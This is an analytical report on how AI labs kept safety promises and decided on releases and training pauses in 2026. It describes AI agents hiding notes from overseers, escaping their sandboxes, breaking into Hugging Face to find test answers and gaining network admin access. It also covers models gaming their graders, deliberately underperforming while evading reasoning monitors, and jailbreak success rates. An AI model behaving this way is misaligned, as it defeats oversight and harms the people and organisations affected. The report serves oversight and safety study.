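Neither audit used confidential information. METR had more information when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. It published the review on October 20, 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from such behaviour was low as of July 2026.

METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

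METR's review supports part of Anthropic's case for replacing its pause rule. The earlier policy never led an outsider to read private evidence and publish an unflattering judgement, as METR did here. METR could also disagree with Anthropic's reasoning while accepting its conclusion, which a simple pass or fail would have hidden.

But METR's reason for agreeing will no longer apply as models improve. The 2023 policy required a lab to stop if its next model would be dangerous and its safeguards were not ready, while the 2026 policy requires the lab to report this and explain what it will do. METR's doubts about the monitoring would have mattered more under the 2023 policy.

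### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise to put resources into safety in July 2023. It formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, gave it four years to work out how to align superintelligence, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Less than a year later, both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never come close to giving it 20%. Those sources may have had grievances, but OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them.

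In a letter to US senators that summer, OpenAI described the promise differently. It wrote that it was committed to giving safety at least 20% of its computing resources over several years, and that it had always meant safety work across the whole company. This broader definition made the promise easier to keep, because a great deal of ordinary product testing counts as safety work. But the promise was also larger, because the 20% now applied to later computing resources as well as those secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by that date and had 1,000 two years later, the original pledge would be worth 20 units in total, or 2% of the later stock, and the new one would be worth 200.

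Nobody outside OpenAI could check either version. Fortune's sources were unsure whether the company had meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or something else. By coincidence, OpenAI gave the same figure in August 2026, when it estimated the compute for its new monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but it is a much smaller share of OpenAI's total compute.

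### Which promises the companies keep

Companies most reliably keep promises to publish information, especially when it also helps sales. In the White House audit, all 16 companies reported what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company fully supported public understanding of the technology's limits and impact. Anthropic has also kept promises to publish less flattering information. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, and it published the first one soon after releasing Opus 4.6.

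Deadlines help companies keep their commitments, and so does having someone with the power to enforce them. In October 2025 OpenAI signed an agreement with the attorney general of California, who could otherwise have opposed its restructuring. One term gave OpenAI a year to add a director who would sit on the board of its non-profit foundation but not on that of the company. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is run by critics, calls this the bare minimum, since 9 of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the requirement, but OpenAI did meet it.

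Companies can also keep their promises by making ones that are easy to keep. Anthropic reported in April that it had achieved two of its new safety goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious research projects, so starting them was enough to meet it. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects, which will be a better test.

The commitments kept least well were those that would have diverted computing power from competition or slowed development. OpenAI reinterpreted its 20% computing commitment, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, which had never stopped a model. Both companies held back some training in 2026, but they did so in response to events, not because an earlier rule required it. A lab's recent incidents may predict its conduct better than its written threshold does.

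California's SB 53 should make written safety commitments harder to withdraw, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It has also given them a reason to promise less in the documents the law covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European law. It kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, partly for practices that go beyond the law, much as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. A regulator could probably fine a company more easily for breaking a legal compliance framework than for breaking one of these separate policies.

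An early dispute shows how much the wording will matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the new law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cyberattacks, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not applied. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods.

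## Release decisions after an admitted risk

A lab that admits a finished model is dangerous still has to decide who may use it, how soon, and which of its abilities to block. In the six cases of admitted risk compared here, labs delayed models, restricted access or filtered answers, but none permanently kept a dangerous level of ability from the public. The table also includes a contrasting case, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released without a safety report. The table shows the number of days between a lab's first public warning about a model and the date ordinary customers could use that model or an equally capable one.

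| Model | Stated risk | What the lab withheld, and from whom | Main safeguards | Days to wide release | What had changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | Fake news, impersonation, spam | The full model, from nearly everyone | Release in stages, a detector for its text | 264 | Others had built a copy, and OpenAI had seen little misuse |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Some answers about weapons, from all but vetted users | Filters, tighter security for the weights | 0 | Nothing, as the safeguards were ready at launch |
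| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | Help for a novice making a biological weapon | Hazardous answers about biology, from all users | Refusals, filters, account bans | About 7 | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 (Anthropic, April 2026) | Cyberattacks | The whole model, from the public; later only its answers on risky topics | Filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model | 63 | New filters, and a head start for defenders |
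| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Cyberattacks by users or by the model itself | The whole model, from customers; later only its advanced hacking abilities | More refusals, filters, monitoring | 29 | Stronger safeguards, and firmer evidence of danger |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, October 2026) | Cyberattacks | Material on cyberattacks, from the model's training | The same removal | 0 | Nothing |
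| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | None stated for this model at launch | The safety report, from the public, for six weeks | Not published at launch | 0 | Does not apply |

### From GPT-2 to the biology precautions of 2025

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI's evidence of danger was mostly the fluency of the samples, including an invented news report about unicorns. It first published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5. By then, two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy, and OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

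Critics have treated GPT-2 as a false alarm ever since, and kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) mentioned it within two days of the Mythos announcement. The lack of visible harm could mean that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. The second is more likely, because a copy of the model was freely available from August 2019 and no disaster followed. OpenAI also had no product to sell at the time, so it gave up little by waiting nine months.

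In 2025 the labs had products to release on deadline, and they prepared their safeguards in advance. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22 under its stricter safety standard because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with a basic scientific education make a weapon of mass destruction. In a small trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers.

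OpenAI followed the same approach with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI later said it had outlined its precautions in June, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. When it released the agent on July 17, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the safeguards. In both cases the admission changed what the model would answer but had little effect on its release date. A lab that builds its safeguards before the test results arrive has no need to wait, so a prompt release isn't evidence of carelessness.

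### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic had no adequate safeguards ready for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic described flaws that the model had found in real software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join them into complete chains.

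Outsiders confirmed much of this. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing attacks. But the danger was greatest for poorly defended targets. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the institute also found the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own.

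Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Simon Willison, a programmer who doesn't work for a lab, thought restricting access sounded necessary (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to release models of that class once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous answers. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model.

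On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop". One week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough.

The two statements can be partly reconciled. On June 2 Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and on June 9 it settled for strong ones that also blocked harmless requests. In fewer than 5% of sessions, Fable's classifiers passed questions about hacking, and most questions about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted overly broad safeguards because, it wrote, "Our priority was to safely release Fable as soon as we could." In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model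 to the public*, Nolan (2026) quoted Anthropic's product manager, Dianne Penn, who said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. Nolan also noted that the company had filed confidentially for its share sale just over a week earlier.

Anthropic had evidence for that confidence. SC Media reported that an automated attacker that could rewind and retry whenever the safeguards blocked it succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, although most of the tasks were simple. In a bug bounty, outsiders made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked on single tasks, but no universal jailbreak, which would work across many kinds of request. The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, but Anthropic still released the model. It argued that nobody can prevent such jailbreaks completely,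 so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for the company to notice. Three days later the US government forced the model off the market over a different jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor.

### Astra

OpenAI's estimate of the danger rose while it prepared Astra for release. On August 7, it could not rule out a Critical rating for cyberattacks, and on September 1, it confirmed that rating.

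OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which company experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a single goal, but no ideas for reaching it. After 29 hours, the model had an attack that worked against a version lacking some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Astra's 100% score on one public benchmark is weaker evidence, because the model sometimes recalled old flaws from its training.

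Irregular, an outside security company, found less evidence of dangerous capability. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so a company that wanted to avoid the label could have cited Irregular's results. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which also made its model look more capable.

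Most users got a model that would rarely help with an attack. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate how a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access programme for vetted defenders. For requests to test a customer's defences by simulating an attack, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, and it refused 91.5% of a set of hard jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

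The evidence on whether Astra might cause harm unprompted was more mixed. OpenAI ran tests in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, much as OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face break-in. Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable across settings.

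Astra was also harder to monitor through its written reasoning, OpenAI's main monitoring method. When testers told Astra to deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this unprompted, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The British institute found that Astra could solve mathematics problems requiring about 31 minutes of work without writing any reasoning, up from under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute did not have enough time to finish testing how Astra behaved as an agent.

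OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month got it the next day. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra artık ChatGPT Plus’a geliyor*, reported on September 5 that OpenAI was opening it to the $20 plan. OpenAI therefore offered the model to ordinary subscribers within four days of giving it the company's highest danger rating.

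### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Grok 4

Users can remove filters from an open model, so Moonshot, a Chinese lab, couldn't have relied on them for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Instead, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in October that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five sixths of the improvement. Moonshot released the weights twelve days after the launch, on November 4 according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

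The removal lowered the score for every user, including legitimate security researchers, and Moonshot could not restore the ability only for people it trusted. It also could not rule out that someone would train the ability back in. Still, a safeguard inside the model is one of the few that remain in place after someone downloads it. Judging by the 81%, general programming skill seems to supply most of what a model needs for hacking, which would make it hard for any lab to remove the danger without making the product worse.

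xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without publishing any results of safety tests. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this reckless. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but it did not publish a model card until August 20. Google had done something similar that spring with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Musk has warned of human extinction for years, so a leader's general warnings are a poor guide to how carefully the company will release a model. Findings about a particular model are a better guide, partly because a company has to run and report tests before it has anything to admit. Since January 2026, California's disclosure law has left less room for a release like Grok 4's.

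### Whether the admission caused the delay

Three of the six admissions came with a release delay of weeks or months, and the other three with little or no delay. The delays have become shorter since 2019, but three cases are too few to show a trend, and OpenAI faced little commercial pressure in the first.

A lab's private test results could have caused both its public warning and the delay, in which case it would have waited even without the warning. Some of the slowdown on Astra began before the warning. Earlier that week, an OpenAI employee told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI was then still responding to the Hugging Face break-in. It had not announced a release date for Astra, and ordinary testing would have taken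 some of the 29 days anyway, so outsiders can't tell how much the danger delayed the release.

Publishing the finding probably mattered more for what happened afterwards. Because Anthropic had said in April that a wide release depended on better safeguards, it had to explain in June why the new ones were good enough. Readers could compare that explanation with what it had written a week before. OpenAI had told the public what Critical meant, so it could not release Astra without claiming that its safeguards met the standard for that level. Neither company had to convince anyone else that its claim was true.

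### Limited access as a way to sell

Restricting a powerful model can be profitable. The first partners for Mythos Preview included Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, which any AI company would like as customers. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, which presumably cost it less than that to provide. It planned to charge them afterward at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 and $50, which was still twice the price of Opus 4.8.

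This resembles how companies sell many scarce products, charging a high price to the few buyers who need the product first and a lower one to everyone else. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. It told subscribers that Fable would leave their plans after two weeks and return when it had enough capacity. If it couldn't serve everyone in June, it might have struggled to in April with a model priced two and a half times as high. Anthropic may therefore have lost fewer sales to the restriction than it appeared to.

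Some of the filters also protect the company. Fable's classifiers block attempts to train a rival model on its answers. Anthropic presents this as a way to stop other developers from releasing similar abilities without safeguards, but it would want to stop them from copying its product anyway. Anthropic also limited how far Fable would help customers develop their own frontier models. A lab might set such a limit because it fears AI building AI or because it wants fewer competitors. At first, Anthropic did not tell customers when it applied the limit. After complaints it made the restriction visible, and the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) records the revision two days after the launch.

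OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show the commercial cost more clearly. After only a day or two without access, many paying users were angry enough that Altman apologised for the rollout and offered them extra use, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI still promoted the model confidently despite its danger rating. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", quoted in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI priced Astra the same as Anthropic priced Fable (Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*).

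Anthropic also risked losing customers in a way that is hard to explain as salesmanship. It began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, although some businesses choose a supplier because it stores nothing. OpenAI kept its promise to store no data for customers who had that arrangement, and as a result can't always explain why its monitor stopped a task. Anthropic later gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because that model was better at hacking, although it had reduced false alarms since Fable 5's launch (Anthropic). If the company had restricted access only to make a launch more exciting, it would have had little reason to keep annoying customers months later. In October it replaced its list of partners with three tiers of access for security professionals, which could be both a sound precaution and a good product line.

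### Whether this is a working safety process

Supporters can point out that a safety process aims to make a useful product safe enough to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI tested their models, found a danger, held the models back, built safeguards and tested those before release. They then withheld mainly the dangerous capabilities. A biologist could use Fable for work outside biology, and a verified defender could get nearly all of Astra's help with finding and fixing flaws. Besides allowing time to prepare filters, the delay let Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. Each flaw they fixed before similar models spread was one fewer for attackers to exploit. Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, never releasing one would have gained only limited time.

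This argument is strongest for misuse by outsiders. Its weak point is that by June, according to Anthropic, the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The company's June 2 announcement did not include the number of flaws its partners had repaired. If most were still unrepaired when Fable went on sale, the public depended more on the classifiers than on the head start.

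Critics can respond that a review process is hard to distinguish from launch planning if it never blocks a release. No frontier lab has announced that it abandoned a model because it was too dangerous, although one might have done so quietly. By comparison, about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves how dangerous their own model was and whether its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's leaders based their decision on Astra partly on a report that the public can see only in summary.

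The safeguards are also imperfect by the labs' own figures. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who tried ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attackers face more obstacles, because OpenAI tested jailbreaks that were unusually hard to block and backs up the refusals with filters and account bans. But no one has shown that such a second layer works well against a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI's monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, and the company had just found that Astra could evade this type of monitoring when told to.

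The record suggests that labs have a working process for limiting known kinds of misuse, and that admitting a danger makes them apply it more carefully. There is much less evidence that they could recognise when a model is too misaligned to release. OpenAI relied on Astra's good behaviour in tests while reporting that the model had become better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. A lab that took its own warnings about loss of control seriously would have waited for outside testers to finish, but OpenAI released the model before the British institute had done so.

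## Training and development decisions after an admitted risk

A lab that holds back a finished model can still use it internally and keep what it learned from building it. If it changes how it trains the next model, it loses progress as well as sales, so training decisions are a harder test of whether a lab acts on its warnings. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training over safety. The pauses were short and partial, and most followed break-ins by the labs' own models. By December, progress at the frontier had not visibly slowed.

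### The break-ins

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious incident, which happened at the company. In May, AI agents that were supposed to train separately and without internet access began leaving notes for one another in shared software. Two weeks later they reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in July did not know about the agents' message board. They had the affected system rebuilt and then restarted tests of the models' hacking ability. The agents soon recreated the board, and within days they broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers.

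The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. A few refused to take part, and some argued against particular tactics. On July 19 the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. A security alert that day finally led the company to begin stopping the tests.

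In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude itself then read, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

On September 9 Anthropic withdrew part of its July explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements about them. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic replayed the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

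Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Axios reported that the institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in all, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

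| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discards three days of training on Mythos Preview |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments and moves engineers to security |
| May | OpenAI's agents start leaving notes for one another and reach the internet |
| July 11 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects the activity and starts stopping tests |
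| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its models' role |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins its own review and stops its hacking tests |
| July 28 | Employees publish the Pacing the Frontier letter |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
| August 4 | The AI Security Institute reports its incident |
| August 7 | OpenAI says Astra may be a Critical danger |
| August 14 | Anthropic says its safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
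| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts its large training run |
| August 31 | Anthropic discloses its own pauses |

### What OpenAI stopped and what it cost

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack, a research model it had never planned to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

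As part of its response to an incident detected on July 19, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for between ten and about forty days. It did not say when the hold began, but the hold was still in force on August 18. OpenAI said it restarted the run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

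Other research continued. OpenAI told Fortune that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. This suggests that the pause limited the size of OpenAI's experiments more than the amount of research, since researchers who can't start a very large run may do more small ones.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a total. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing power. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power that monitored models use to produce their output. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the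 model's actions and reasoning.

Over a year, the monitoring could slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Suppose a training programme uses 100 units of computing power, 60 of them for inference. Monitoring would add 12 units, so the programme would take 12% longer on the same hardware. OpenAI would lose about 39 days of work a year, compared with 14 for the pause. The inference share is hypothetical, and the added delay would be smaller because some monitoring already existed and OpenAI can buy more hardware. Still, permanently using this much computing power for monitoring is better evidence of a changed process than a two-week pause, provided that OpenAI continues it without outside scrutiny.

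It is less clear how much this improves safety. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved the monitors used in its investigation based on what it knew the agents had done, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test. A faster alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in May a team saw warning signs but did not trigger an adequate response. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is meant to prevent that.

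### What Anthropic changed before and after the break-ins

Anthropic had been interrupting training since the winter but disclosed this only on August 31. In February it found that Mythos Preview was learning to get high scores from its graders instead of doing its tasks well. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to raise its score for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved before the model had learned these behaviors, discarded three days of training, and changed the tasks that had taught them.

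By spring Anthropic was creating training environments, the tasks and scoring systems used in reinforcement learning, faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. Training could continue with existing environments during the freeze. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after the problems were fixed.

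For the security effort that began the same month, Anthropic moved some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. It also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers, about 5% of its workforce based on the company's size in September, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet fixed criteria before returning to its previous work.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to take these measures, even if its leaders did not fear a catastrophe. A model that games its tests writes worse code for customers, and a thief who stole its weights could sell a copy. But Anthropic took the measures without publicity, so they are hard to explain as advertising. That same February, it withdrew its public promise to pause training if its safeguards were not ready. The company evidently found a short interruption to fix a model easier to accept than an open-ended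 commitment to stop.

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a system to block attempts to escape them. It also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual check or a better blocking system. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models. This makes the pause sound broader than it was, since Anthropic described pausing only particular environments.

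One experiment offers some evidence that fixing training environments makes models safer. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The effect may be smaller in ordinary training, because the experiment used a high concentration of faulty environments and another AI system simulated the results of the model's actions. Anthropic also said that cheating was not the only cause of misalignment.

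Later models did better but were still not reliable. In a simulation based on one of the July incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took comparably harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic's new blocking system reliably caught such behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

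### Why Anthropic first said it need not pause

On August 14 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI announced its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described this as an unusual reversal because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public. By then Anthropic had already stopped some tests and was probably still holding back some training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* later contrasted Anthropic's disclosure of the paused work with its August 14 statement.

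The two statements are technically compatible, since Anthropic argued in August that its models' abilities did not require a general pause, and it had paused only particular kinds of training and testing. But the first statement alone would have misled readers about what the company was doing.

If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it would have announced its pause before OpenAI did. It may have kept quiet because it was still investigating, because a pause would have seemed to confirm that its safeguards had failed, or because it was preparing to sell shares. Anthropic disclosed its pause on August 31, after the press had treated OpenAI's as a sign of responsibility, which made the disclosure less risky.

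### What caused the pauses

Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the Pacing the Frontier letter. Roon, an online commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". The letter probably did not cause the first stops, because OpenAI began stopping tests nine days before it and Anthropic five days before it. According to Nolan, the break-ins also prompted the letter, so the letter and the pauses have a common cause. Roon seemed to recognise this, adding that the labs should act "proactively" next time.

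The letter may still have encouraged the labs to extend their pauses or talk about them publicly. It also affected their vocabulary. OpenAI called its August 18 announcement "Pacing model development", and Forlini noted that the title echoed the letter. The February rollback and the April measures came months before the letter and the July incidents, so neither can explain them.

OpenAI played down the break-in as a reason for its new safeguards, even though it had stopped its riskiest work immediately afterwards and its August 18 post named the incident first of two developments behind its decisions. A source told Axios that the incident had started a broader shift in how the labs thought about scaling safely. A company has an obvious interest in presenting emergency measures as part of a longer plan, but OpenAI did have a second reason, its Astra model. Axios noted that OpenAI's Preparedness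 Framework required it to slow work on Astra, so this earlier written promise probably had some effect there, though it does not explain why the company stopped tests in July.

Ordinary self-protection is a strong alternative explanation. The agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's network, and any company in that position would shut systems down and repair them, whatever its leaders thought about human extinction. This explains the first days well, but it doesn't fully explain the hold on the largest run, because OpenAI said it was also waiting for more evidence that its models would behave.

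OpenAI also had reason to reassure its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other prominent people in safety-related roles. The government was also briefing companies on how it would examine new models, and OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay before announcing it. The risk of losing staff and the prospect of government examination would both have been reasons to act cautiously even if the leaders were not very worried, but the break-in fits the timing of the July stops better than either.

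OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review and is the best-documented case of one lab's admission changing another's training. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the day the review started and later paused the higher-risk training environments because of what it found. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic would probably have used those environments for longer. But OpenAI may not deserve much credit for the disclosure, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16 and might have traced it to OpenAI.

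In most of these cases, the labs saw a model misbehave, stopped some work, and told the public later. This order is sensible in an emergency, but it means the August statements mostly reported changes in training rather than causing them.

### What outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, investigated OpenAI's incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, and said they had noted every place where OpenAI removed information important to their conclusions. According to Nolan, Redwood said the agents were seeking higher scores rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. The investigators studied the models' behaviour, so their report is not an audit of OpenAI's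 pause.

Anthropic's own agreement with METR, signed by September 9, was broader and also covered records from outside the period of the incidents. The initial eight weeks would have ended in early November, but the two could extend the agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents, so Anthropic's account is still the main evidence about those incidents.

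The AI Security Institute published its own investigation of Mythos 5 in October, alongside Anthropic's. The institute had no product to protect, but it did have a stake in the findings because it had run the test and chosen to allow internet access. It no longer allows that access by default.

### From September to December

Jakub Pachocki wrote on September 6 that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until the industry had common safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. The company had restarted its large training run six days before the release.

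OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by early December Anthropic's strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, pointed out that Anthropic's newly published charts also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on a combined measure of ability. Anthropic was therefore still producing stronger models while Dario Amodei was calling for slower progress. This does not break his promise, because he had said pacing was compatible with regular releases, but it is not evidence of a slowdown either.

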